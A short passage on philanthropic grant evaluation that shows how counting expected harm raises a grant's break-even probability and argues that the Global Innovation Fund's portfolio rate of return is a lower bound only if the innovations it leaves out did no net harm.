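Suppose Grant B, with its 5% chance of producing $4 million, also has a 5% chance of doing $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $100,000, which raises the break-even probability from 2.5% to 5%. The grant now only breaks even, though its chance of success hasn't changed.

Ignoring harm can also inflate the measured return of a whole portfolio. The Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* follows Kremer's method. It takes an early portfolio of 38 innovations and compares the benefits of a few fast-growing ones with the cost of all 38. The result is a minimum return for the portfolio only if the innovations left out did no net harm.
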